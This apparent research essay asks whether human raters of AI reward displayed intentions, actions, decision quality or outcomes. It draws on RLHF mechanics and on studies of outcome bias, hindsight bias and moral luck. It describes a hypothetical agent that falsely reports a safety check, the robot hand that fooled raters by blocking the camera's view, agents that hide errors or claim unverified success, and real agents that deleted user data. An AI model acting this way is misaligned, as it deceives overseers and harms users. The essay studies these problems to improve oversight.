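# Do human raters reward what an AI seems to intend rather than what it did?

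## What a rater can judge: reasons, decisions, actions and results

A *rater* is anyone who scores or compares AI outputs, such as a paid contractor or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. Developers use ratings to train a system to produce more of what raters liked, and both developers and their customers use ratings to choose between finished systems. A rater may see what an AI wrote about its plans, what it did, how things turned out, or some mixture of these, and must give a single score or preference. Few experiments have directly tested which of these the ratings depend on when people rate real AI output. Much of the relevant evidence comes from people judging other people, or judging machines they have only read about.

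### How ratings train a system

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what raters prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same request, and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

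Very little of this requires the rater to be present. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips. Making those choices took one person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model applied whatever the rater was responding to in those clips to the experience the rater never saw.

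Developers could have people write good answers instead. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, point out that judging an answer is easier, faster and cheaper than writing one, and that a comparison carries extra information about which of two answers is better. The usual reward model turns this information into scores with a simple formula. If answers $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the chance that a rater prefers $i$ is

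$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons, so choosing an answer because the work was careful produces the same data point as choosing it because it sounded careful. Because the reward model learns from human approval, training can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the limits that better technique cannot remove.

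RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics or code, developers can often check a model's answer automatically and reward the model based on the result. Human preference matters most where no such check exists.

Ratings used to choose between systems don't change the models. On the website Arena, for example, users compare responses from two anonymous models. A company choosing an agent for its staff could similarly compare candidates on a few trial jobs. Choosing between models still creates some selection pressure, but less than training does. Shah and colleagues consider a developer who chooses the saved version of a model that a monitor flags least often. That version might be the one that best hides its bad behaviour, though they expect this effect to be minor.

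### Three agents and a full disk

Suppose a user asks an AI agent, which can act on a computer as well as answer questions, to free some disk space. The disk holds a large folder of old project files, and a backup should exist elsewhere.

Agent A checks the backup, deletes the folder, and truthfully writes that it has checked the backup. It has a 1% chance of losing data, since a backup can look fine and still be damaged. Agent B deletes the folder without checking, has a 20% chance of losing data, and reports only that it has deleted the folder. Agent C acts as Agent B does, with the same risk, but falsely writes the same sentence as Agent A.

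The percentages are invented, but the situation is realistic. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes a coding agent that erased a developer's whole D: drive after being asked to clear a project's cache. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports another that destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. Researchers who catalogue agents' faults have named what Agents B and C do. The list in *trajectory-judge* (2026) includes the "skipped precondition", such as paying a refund without confirming that the customer is eligible, and the "unsupported claim", a final reply that asserts something nothing in the run supports. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) has a category for agents that declare a task done without any substantive check when one was available.

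### Five things a rating can follow

The *displayed intention* is the aim that an AI's words present, whether or not that aim guided its actions. Agent C, for example, displays care. Raters can observe a displayed intention if they see the words. These may be a closing message or a *reasoning trace* (the text a model writes before its answer or action), shown in full or as a summary. Raters cannot observe whether the trace is *faithful*, meaning that it states the considerations that determined what the model did.

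The *attributed intention* is the aim a rater believes the AI had. A rater can infer it from the AI's words, a log of its commands, or a result such as a ruined disk. A rater who thinks Agent C is careful may give it a higher score, whether or not software has aims.

The *action* is what the agent did on the machine, which here is the deletion and the check before it, if there was one. Raters can observe the action if the system keeps a log and they read it. The *outcome* is what happened in the world afterwards, including the part due to luck. It can in principle be observed, but often only late. The user may discover the loss months later, when looking for an old file, and by then the rating has long been in the training data.

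*Decision quality* is how good a choice was given what could be known when it was made. Raters can't see it directly, so they have to infer it from the log and an estimate of how often backups fail. The example stipulates failure rates of 1% and 20%, but a real rater sees a single deletion and whether the folder survived. Raters may be tempted to judge the decision by that result instead. Psychologists call this *outcome bias* when the result adds no information about the decision's quality.

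Shah and colleagues set a far higher standard for oversight of very capable systems. They want feedback to be as good as that of a person who understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect. For such a rater, the reasons the AI displays would be the same as its actual reasons. They also allow that some of an AI's reasons may not be expressible in words, such as when a model has learned a statistical pattern that has no short description.

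### Which ratings separate the agents

| What the rating follows | What the rater must see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of a single run | Whether the data survived | Usually a three-way tie |
| Average outcome of many runs | Whether the data survived, each time | A (99% safe) above B and C (80% each) |
| Actions on the machine | The log | A above B and C, which tie |
| Decision quality | The log, and how often backups fail | A above B and C, which tie |
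| Displayed intention | The message | A and C tie, above B |
| Truth of the message | The message and the log | A and B pass, C fails |
| Attributed intention, from words alone | The message | A and C tie, above B |
| Attributed intention, from words and actions | The message and the log | A above B, and B probably above C |

Only the last row separates all three agents, and using it requires a rater to read both the message and the log and to mark the agent down for a false report. A rater could also combine rows, for example by scoring the decision and then deducting points for the lie. Ratings of displayed intention give the worst agent the same score as the best.

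Outcomes can distinguish A from B, but it takes many runs. If each agent runs once, independently, both keep the data 79% of the time. Agent A does better in 19.8% of pairs of runs, and Agent B in 0.8%. If raters choose at random when the results match, they prefer A in 59.5% of comparisons, which gives a score gap of about 0.4 under the formula above. Raters who read the log and preferred A 95% of the time would produce a gap of about 2.9. Outcomes produce no gap between B and C, regardless of the number of runs.

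Rating set-ups differ in how much of this they show raters. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a company's data team compared finished products of coding agents without knowing which checking procedure each agent had followed. To judge a Breakout game, they moved the paddle, cleared some bricks and let the ball drop. That is a sensible way to find out whether a procedure improves the product, but these raters could not tell whether an agent had checked its work or falsely claimed to. Even a full recording of the run may not be enough. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three clips when the user wanted one video and then claimed to have finished. Two automated judges passed the run, and a third system found the error by reading the machine's media store.

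### The robot hand

The best-known case of raters rewarding how an action looked comes from the same 2017 work as the backflip. Raters judged video clips of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. OpenAI reports that the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters could not easily judge depth in the clips, so a hand in front of the ball looked much like a hand around it. They approved of what they saw, the reward model learned to predict their approval, and training reinforced the behavior. To fix this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, but kept the same method of rating.

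This case is more direct evidence than most because people were judging real AI behaviour. But they saw an appearance of success. The hand wrote nothing and displayed no intention, good or bad, and nothing suggests that raters gave it credit for trying. They were probably trying to rate the outcome and got it wrong. The case therefore shows that training can exploit a rater's mistaken belief about results. We would need other evidence to show that it can also exploit a mistaken belief about motives.

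*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such mistakes mathematically. In the model, the rater makes some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and bases the rating on the average value of the possibilities, weighted by that belief. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages. If the rater thinks an installation with a clean log is unlikely to have failed, the agent gets a better rating by hiding the errors.

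The same arithmetic works for the backup. Suppose a rater who sees only messages is 90% confident that Agent C's claim "I checked" is true. To that rater, the deletion carries a risk of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. If the rater thinks there is a 30% chance that Agent B checked without mentioning it, B's risk is 14.3%. The true risk for both is 20%. This stretches the model a little, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, and they don't consider an AI that reports on its own results. Their evidence also consists of proofs and simulations, with no human raters. Still, in this example a rater who cares only about the risk to the data will mark Agent C above Agent B because C says it checked, so high marks for a well-meaning message don't necessarily show that raters value good intentions.

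### Outcome-based and process-based supervision

*Outcome-based supervision* rewards an AI for its final result, while *process-based supervision* rewards it for the steps it takes, whatever the result. Lambert describes a reward model for each in mathematics, where the distinction is clearest. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labeled right or wrong by their final answer alone, so a solution with faulty steps counts as right if its answer is correct. A process reward model learns from labels that mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect.

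When an agent acts in the world, luck and obstacles also affect the result. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had people label real runs of a web-browsing agent for both outcome and process. The outcome question was "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" The process score measured how well the agent carried out each part of the job, without penalty for things it could not control. An agent that found the right product and then hit a login wall failed on outcome but got full marks on process. Agents lost process marks for skipping a required step or claiming success without evidence, so Agents B and C would lose marks even when the files survived.

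On 106 of these runs, each judged by at least two raters, the raters agreed less about process than about outcome. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.36 to 0.45 for process and 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome. After seeing an automated checker's verdict and reasoning, the raters changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute these changes to failures that the raters had missed, even though they had the recordings, but some may reflect deference to the checker.

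The word "process" also has two meanings, the actions in the log and the reasoning in the text. In approval feedback, one proposal that Shah and colleagues discuss, an overseer rewards plans and reasoning that look good, without waiting for their consequences. A process reward based on the log favours Agent A over both of the others, but one based only on the text rewards Agent C as much as Agent A. The case for process-based supervision therefore depends partly on whether raters are rewarding the actions or the reasoning.

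### The possible answers

"What the AI did" can mean its actions, its decision or the result, so the question has more than two possible answers. If ratings follow outcomes, an Agent C that lost no data will outrank an Agent A whose 1% chance of losing data came true. If they follow decision quality, Agent A will stay ahead even after losing the data. If they follow visible actions, raters will reward checking even where it was pointless. If they follow attributed intention, the ranking will depend on what raters have read. Agent C will do as well as Agent A among raters who see only the messages, and probably worse than Agent B among those who open the log. Raters may instead combine several of these, and weigh them differently depending on whether they know the consequences yet and whether they can see the AI's reasoning.

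## Judging a decision by how it turned out

Suppose Agent A checks the backup, deletes the folder, and loses data, which had a 1% chance of happening. A rater who then gives it a low mark may be making a mistake or drawing a sensible conclusion, depending on what else the rater knows. Psychologists have studied judgments like this since the 1970s, but hardly any of the evidence concerns AI. In almost all of the studies, people judged other people's decisions, usually in written medical cases or simple gambles.

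### When the outcome is irrelevant

Much of the later research builds on *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). The paper treats a decision as a bet made with only the information available at the time. It defines outcome bias as letting the outcome change the rating of a decision when it reveals nothing about how good the bet was.

The last part of the definition matters because people who use outcomes to judge decisions are not necessarily biased. Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information by who has it. *Actor information* is known only to the decision maker when deciding. *Judge information* is known only to the person who later evaluates the decision, and in their experiments it is the outcome. *Joint information* is known to both. If there is any actor information, the outcome can be a clue to it. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded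 can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly, perhaps by ignoring a warning that outsiders never saw.

If the judge knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew, the outcome adds no information about how good the decision was, so any effect it has on the rating is bias. If the judge knows less, some effect is justified and only the excess is bias, but measuring the excess requires knowing how much the outcome should have counted. Baron and Hershey avoided this problem by telling their subjects the odds and stating that the decision maker knew nothing more.

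### Surgery, roulette and cards

Their first experiment gave 20 students a questionnaire of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another, placed far from the first in the questionnaire, the man dies. The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to rate the quality of the thinking.

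On average, decisions scored 0.70 points higher when they ended well. Students rated the success higher in 44.3% of matched pairs and the failure higher in 9.3%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. The physician's decision to do the bypass averaged 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death. The true effect may be larger, since many students said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating.

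Baron and Hershey asked only the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven still showed the bias, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcomes.

The students may have distrusted the stated odds, since the odds in real medicine are rarely so exact. A further experiment therefore used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, and participants rated each choice from −30 to 30. When a man gave up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, they rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. Even when he took the sure $200 instead, the gamble's result affected the ratings, which averaged 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

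The bias also affected whom people would trust in future, which is closer to the problem of choosing between AI systems. In one experiment, subjects predicted a physician's competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. The physician made the decision but did not perform the operation, so a death could not reflect poor surgical skill. The analysis left out anyone who thought outcomes should count, including one person who explained that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." The remaining subjects still rated physicians 3.4 points higher when the outcome was good.

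In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one condition, the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer reds, and makes less sense after a red one, so the classmate who lost had made the better decision. But of the students who read that the classmate lost, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 3 became more willing. Of those who read that the classmate won, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing. Many students didn't change their minds, but those who did mostly favored the classmate who won, despite the worse decision.

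### The 2023 replication

Twenty students are a small sample, and each saw both endings of the same story. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, using preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Each participant read only one ending, which is closer to ordinary rating, where nobody sees what would have happened with different luck.

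| Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The 1988 figures for the same case were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two studies' designs differ, so a direct comparison is unreliable. The new study may have accidentally strengthened the effect, because participants had to answer comprehension questions correctly before rating the decision, including one on whether the operation had succeeded.

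The two studies found different views on whether outcomes should count. In 1988, nearly everyone said that outcomes were irrelevant. In 2023, average agreement that outcomes should count was between 4.13 and 4.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people said that outcomes shouldn't count, and they showed the bias too (*d* = 0.64), although the estimate is imprecise because the group was so small.

One possible reason is that the 1988 students, unlike the 2023 participants, had seen the same decision end both ways, which makes it rather obvious that the decision itself hadn't changed. The 2023 participants also answered the question just after giving their rating, so some may have been defending it. Others may use "good decision" to mean one that worked. It would be unwise to assume that raters will set outcomes aside as irrelevant, since most of the 2023 participants apparently didn't see them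 that way.

Participants' short written justifications would not have revealed that the outcome influenced their ratings, either. Aiyer and colleagues classified only 116 of the 705 justifications as being about the outcome.

### Hindsight bias

A bad outcome can also lower a rating by changing how likely the outcome seems to have been. After the loss, a rater might decide that backups fail all the time and that any competent agent would have made a second copy. This is *hindsight bias*, judging a result to have been more predictable once it is known. The rater's mistake is in the estimate of the risk, since someone who believed the risk was high would be right to criticize the decision. In outcome bias, by contrast, the rater accepts that Agent A took a 1% risk and still marks it down for the lost files.

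The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible results. Some learned no result, while others read that one of the four had happened, which was often false. English-speaking students who learned no result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all the events, reporting a result raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

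Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they had not known the result. The reported result still gained 9.2 points, not significantly less than before. Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who read of a Gurkha victory thought it mattered much less. A rater reading an agent's log after a data loss could easily do the same and pick out whichever command now looks reckless.

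Fischhoff concedes that some updating could be reasonable. A judge who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars should raise the estimate of their chances in the next one after seeing them win again. For a unique event nobody can compute the correct probability, so the experiment cannot show how much of the shift was a mistake. Estimates also shifted when people were told a false outcome, which is stronger evidence of a mistake. Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants (*d* = 0.60) and two failures, in 2024 and 2025.

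Baron and Hershey stated the odds to rule out hindsight bias. Outside the laboratory, people usually aren't told the odds, so hindsight bias can add to outcome bias. When people judge accidents, most of the outcome's effect may come from a change in how likely they think the harm was. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, trace the effect to differing estimates of that likelihood when each participant sees only one ending. Ten further experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, with 2,043 participants, also found that harmful outcomes made harm seem more probable and the person therefore more negligent. This suggests that giving raters a reliable figure for how often backups fail would remove some of the problem, but not all of it, since outcomes still affected the judgments of the 1988 students and the 2023 participants, who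 were given the odds.

### Doctors reviewing doctors

Trained professionals might be less swayed by outcomes than students and online volunteers are. Medicine is the best place to check this, because physicians routinely review each other's cases after something has gone wrong.

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anesthesia had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The patient was injured in both versions, so these shifts show the effect of the injury's severity, not of a bad outcome compared with a good one.

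In Caplan and colleagues' study and the bypass experiments of 1988 and 2023, all the reviewers learned an outcome, so the results can't show whether bad outcomes lower ratings or good ones raise them. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch physicians four emergency cases, each randomly assigned a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The care ranged from excellent to poor. The physicians judged whether it was adequate. They also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been, which measures hindsight bias separately.

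| Case (quality of care as designed) | Rated adequate after bad / no / good outcome | Estimated chance of a bad outcome after bad / no / good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% / 84% / 88% | 32% / 15% / 20% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% / 31% / 43% | 44% / 32% / 32% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% / 8% / 24% | 62% / 49% / 38% |

When the care was good, nearly all of the difference came from the bad outcome, which roughly halved the share of physicians who called the care adequate. Few physicians called the poor care adequate to begin with, so a bad outcome could not lower that share much, but a good outcome tripled it. Years of experience made no difference to the physicians' ratings. If people who rate AI agents behave similarly, they will punish careful agents for bad luck and excuse careless agents when the result happens to be good. The second error is probably harder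 to notice, because people seldom investigate a job that went well.

The fourth case, a headache with excellent care, showed no effect on either measure. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the physicians all recognized that the bad outcome was rare, whichever version they had read. Raters may not forgive all unlikely bad outcomes, such as Agent A's 1% loss. The outcome had a large effect in the bypass case, where the patient's risk of death was also fairly small, at 8%.

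*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that making raters explain themselves will get them to concentrate on the decision. In the study, 62 supervisors of Dutch trainee doctors scored the reasoning in six written cases, wrote feedback, and then scored it again. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or turns out to have the clot, but the trainee's omission is the same.

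The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on either side of the Dutch pass mark of 6. About 97% of the points in the written feedback concerned the reasoning process, and hardly any mentioned the result. But the supervisors made 31% more negative points when the patient came to harm. Writing the feedback didn't change the scores. The comments read as judgments of the process, even though the outcome affected how hard the supervisors looked for faults. Van Sassen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zwaan in which physicians found twice as many errors in the same diagnostic work when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

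This is a problem for process-based supervision of AI. Even if a developer asks raters to score each step of an agent's work regardless of the final result, and the raters comment on each step in detail, their scores may still depend on the result if they know it.

### How much a result should count

In all these experiments, the judges knew or could read what the decision maker had done. People who rate AI often see much less. A rater who can't see the process should use the outcome.

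Take a rater who knows that the agent was either the careful Agent A, with its 1% chance of losing data, or the careless Agent B, with its 20% chance. Both are equally likely, and the rater has no log and no message. If the data is lost, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the agent was B:

$$P(B \mid \text{loss}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 95\%$$

If the data survives, the probability is

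$$P(B \mid \text{no loss}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 45\%$$

A loss is therefore strong evidence of carelessness, because careless agents lose data twenty times as often as careful ones. But careless agents usually get good results too, so a good result is very weak evidence of care. It would take 14 successful deletions in a row to bring the probability of B below 5%.

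Suppose the rater thinks careful work deserves 9 out of 10 and careless work deserves 3. If the rater can't see the process, the fairest mark is the average of the two, weighted by these probabilities, which is about 3.3 after a loss and 6.3 after a success. These marks depend heavily on the outcome, but they aren't biased. They are not very useful, however, because over many jobs Agent A would average 6.3 and Agent B 5.7, although the rater believes that their work differs by 6 points.

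A rater with the full log knows whether the agent checked, so the probability that it was B is already 0 or 1, and the result doesn't change it. The right mark is 9 for A and 3 for B, whether or not the data survived. A rater who deducts marks for a loss is counting the risk twice.

The one exception, which Baron and Hershey also allow, is that the result of one decision can teach people about the odds in similar decisions. If nobody knows how often backups fail, a loss suggests that they fail more often than people thought. Both agents should then be more careful next time, but the loss doesn't make the earlier decision any worse.

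Researchers have argued about how far to take this defence of outcomes. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticized other studies for treating all use of outcomes as a bias without establishing that it was one. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions lead to bad results, a bad result must have come from a bad decision. This inference is deductively invalid, but it can be sound as a claim about probabilities, as in the 95% example above. Its strength depends on how much more often bad decisions fail than good ones, and on how much the judge already knew.

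Baron and Hershey add a proviso that matters a great deal for AI. Judging by outcomes is most useful, they write, when a judge has little else to go on, and especially when decision makers are "motivated to deceive their evaluators" about what they knew. Agent C fits this description, at least in its effects. It doesn't check, and reports that it did. A rater who reads only the message and is 90% sure that it's true should give a 10% probability to a false report. After a loss this becomes

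$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.20}{0.1 \times 0.20 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 69\%$$

A rater who trusted the agent should become fairly suspicious after one lost folder. If the data survives, the probability of a false report falls only from 10% to about 8%, so a success adds almost nothing to the agent's credibility. Telling raters to ignore outcomes would make sense if they had a reliable log, but if they have only the agent's own report, they would lose the only evidence the agent didn't write.

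Even pure outcome bias can favour the better agent over many ratings, because good decisions usually produce better results. If raters with the full log took 2 points off for every loss, Agent A would lose 0.02 points per job on average and Agent B 0.4. The bias does more damage when the better choice's failures are easier to see. If patients who survive the bypass live to 70 and those who refuse it live to 65, the operation adds 3.8 years on average, even after counting the deaths it causes. But a surgeon who operates on 100 such patients will have about 8 deaths to explain, while one who always refuses to operate will have none.

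### Outcomes of decisions made by AI

To measure outcome bias towards an AI, researchers would have to show people the same decision, with all the relevant information the AI had, and change only the result. Very few experiments come close to this, and apparently none had raters judge complete logs from a real AI agent.

Most related research varies something other than the outcome. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked people about blame and foreseeability when an AI helped cause harm. It varied how much freedom the AI had to choose its goals and methods, and participants held the AI more responsible when it chose its methods, whether or not it also chose its goals. Every outcome was harmful, so the experiment can't show what difference a harmless outcome would have made.

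Other work varies whether people learn the outcome. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who received feedback on outcomes trusted the AI's advice more overall, but they were also more likely to trust it too much or too little. Their performance didn't improve nearly as much as their trust. Because they were using a real AI system's advice, this result is more relevant than one from a story about surgeons. But an AI's past results are legitimate evidence of its accuracy, so some change in trust was justified. The effect on performance suggests that people overreacted to this evidence, which is not the same as outcome bias. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) uses outcome bias, along with hindsight bias, to explain how people adjust their trust in automation from one interaction to the next. The evidence it cites for outcome bias comes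 from people judging medical decisions, gambles, business decisions and football players.

Raters may also respond to whether a decision benefits them. Esch (2025) varied whether an AI system that allocates resources reached a favourable decision, and measured how fair people thought it was and how much they trusted it. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm has received a bad outcome, but the refusal may have been correct and need not have involved luck. People could give lower ratings because they dislike being refused, without any outcome bias.

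Some experiments that described machines to participants have directly compared good and bad consequences, but they asked about legitimacy or blame, and the results were mixed. People considered an algorithm's decisions more legitimate when they turned out well, but in another experiment they were *less* willing to blame a robot for a bad outcome than for a neutral one. The medical results therefore may not carry over to machines unchanged.

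Recordings of real agents can't settle the question unless researchers also vary the ending. The raters in Rosset and colleagues' study of web-browsing agents scored process and outcome separately, but each run had only one ending, so a low process score after a failed run could reflect bad work, outcome bias or both. The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show raters the log of an agent deleting a folder, tell them how often backups fail, and randomly assign them a last line saying that the files either survived or were lost. A second version could show only the agent's message, to test whether raters rely on the outcome more when it is better evidence about the agent's decision.

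## How intention and outcome weigh when people reward or choose others

The experiments on outcome bias kept the decision the same and varied the result. To compare the weight of results and intentions, researchers have to vary both, so that some good intentions end badly and some bad ones end well. Psychologists have done this with written stories and with games played for money. The participants were all judging other people, not machines. Their answers depended a good deal on whether they were judging if an act was wrong, deciding how much to punish or reward it, or choosing whether to deal with the person again.

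### Wrongness, blame and punishment

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) opens with two men who both choose to drive home drunk and lose control of their cars. Only by luck does Hal hit a tree while Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal can expect a $250 fine, and Peter faces 2.5 to 15 years in prison.

Philosophers call this *moral luck*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines it as judging someone correctly on moral grounds even though much of what they are judged for depends on factors beyond their control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in the 1970s. Most people accept that nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't control, but few would fine Peter only $250.

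Cushman wanted to know which moral judgments depend on this kind of luck. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding a piece of metal her partner is holding. Readers learn whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will reach it, and whether it does. Separate groups of 160 online volunteers each answered one question about Jenny and the characters in seven similar stories. The table gives the share of the variation in average answers that each fact explained.

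| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The harm made almost no difference to whether people called the act wrong, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. Jenny's beliefs and desires together explained more of that variation than the harm did. The exact percentages would probably change if the stories involved deaths instead of burns, so the contrast between the wrongness question and the blame and punishment questions is more informative than any single figure.

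Cushman thinks that two mental processes compete when people judge someone. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and examine the person's state of mind. He tested this with a story about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing the rival is deathly allergic to them. In one version the rival is fine. In the other, the rival dies because the salad also contained hazelnuts. The runner does and intends the same thing in both versions, but 34.5% of participants gave him no prison time when the rival died, and 19.5% did when the rival lived. In a second sample the figures were 45% and 16%. Apparently, once some people had found another cause for the death, they stopped considering the attempted murder.

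These results can be read in other ways. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Session 15 Cushman, “Crime and Punishment”*, suggest that people who read about the hazelnuts may have been deciding whether the poisoner was responsible for the death, which he wasn't. The notes also point out that "how much should she be punished?" can be a question about the act of punishing rather than what she did. Someone might think that Jenny did nothing very wrong and still favour a penalty, because it would deter others or because her injured partner deserves something.

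A problem that matters more for AI is that Cushman varied what the people in the stories believed, but not what they *should* have believed. Agent B, which deletes the folder without checking the backup, doesn't match any version of Jenny. It shows no wish to lose the files and no expectation of losing them, but it should have checked. Nobes (2023) examined this kind of carelessness in human accidents. As in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, participants judged people more negligent when the outcome was worse, and this accounted for most of the outcome's effect on blame and wrongness. The outcome also affected punishment directly. Participants usually punished heavily only if they both thought the person was negligent and knew the accident had ended badly. If raters treated AI agents the same way, they would penalize Agent B heavily when it lost the data but rarely when it didn't.

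### A game with three dice

The participants in these studies said what they thought should happen to fictional characters. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, by Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), people responded to real partners, with real money. One player, the allocator, chose one of three dice and rolled it to divide $10 with another player, the responder. On the selfish die, four of the six faces gave the allocator everything, one split the money evenly, and one gave everything to the responder. The fair die made an even split most likely, and the generous die usually gave everything to the responder. The choice of die showed what the allocator was trying to do, but any die could produce any of the three results.

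The responder could add up to $9 to the allocator's payoff or subtract up to $9, at no personal cost. Both players knew that the experimenters carried out these changes in only one game in ten, so an allocator who chose the fair die was unlikely to be trying to earn a reward. Responders committed in advance to a response for each of the nine combinations of die and result.

Thirty pairs played this version. Eleven responders based what they gave on the result alone, 14 on both the result and the choice of die, and none on the choice of die alone. The other five gave the full $9 whatever happened. On average, a stingy result cost the allocator $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one cost $1.47. Confusion about the dice probably doesn't explain this. When asked to guess which die the allocator would choose, 28 of the 30 responders cited the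 die's most likely result as their reason.

About half of the $4.29 difference apparently came from responders evening out the payoffs rather than judging the allocator. Another 30 pairs used a single die with equal chances of each result, so the allocator had no choice to make, and responders still gave $2.17 less after a stingy result. The remaining $2.12 appeared only when the allocator had some control over the result, so responders were holding allocators accountable for bad luck when it followed a choice.

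Allocators got $2.54 more after a generous result than after an even split. The difference was almost the same, $2.53, when they had no choice of die, so responders were probably compensating allocators who had ended up with nothing.

Responders gave no significant extra reward for choosing the generous die over the fair one. The estimated bonus was 35 cents, with a statistical uncertainty range from a loss of about 55 cents to a gain of about $1.25. A small reward for generosity is therefore possible, but these responders clearly used intentions more to subtract money than to add it. If raters of AI did the same, a system would benefit from not seeming selfish or careless, but seeming especially kind would add little.

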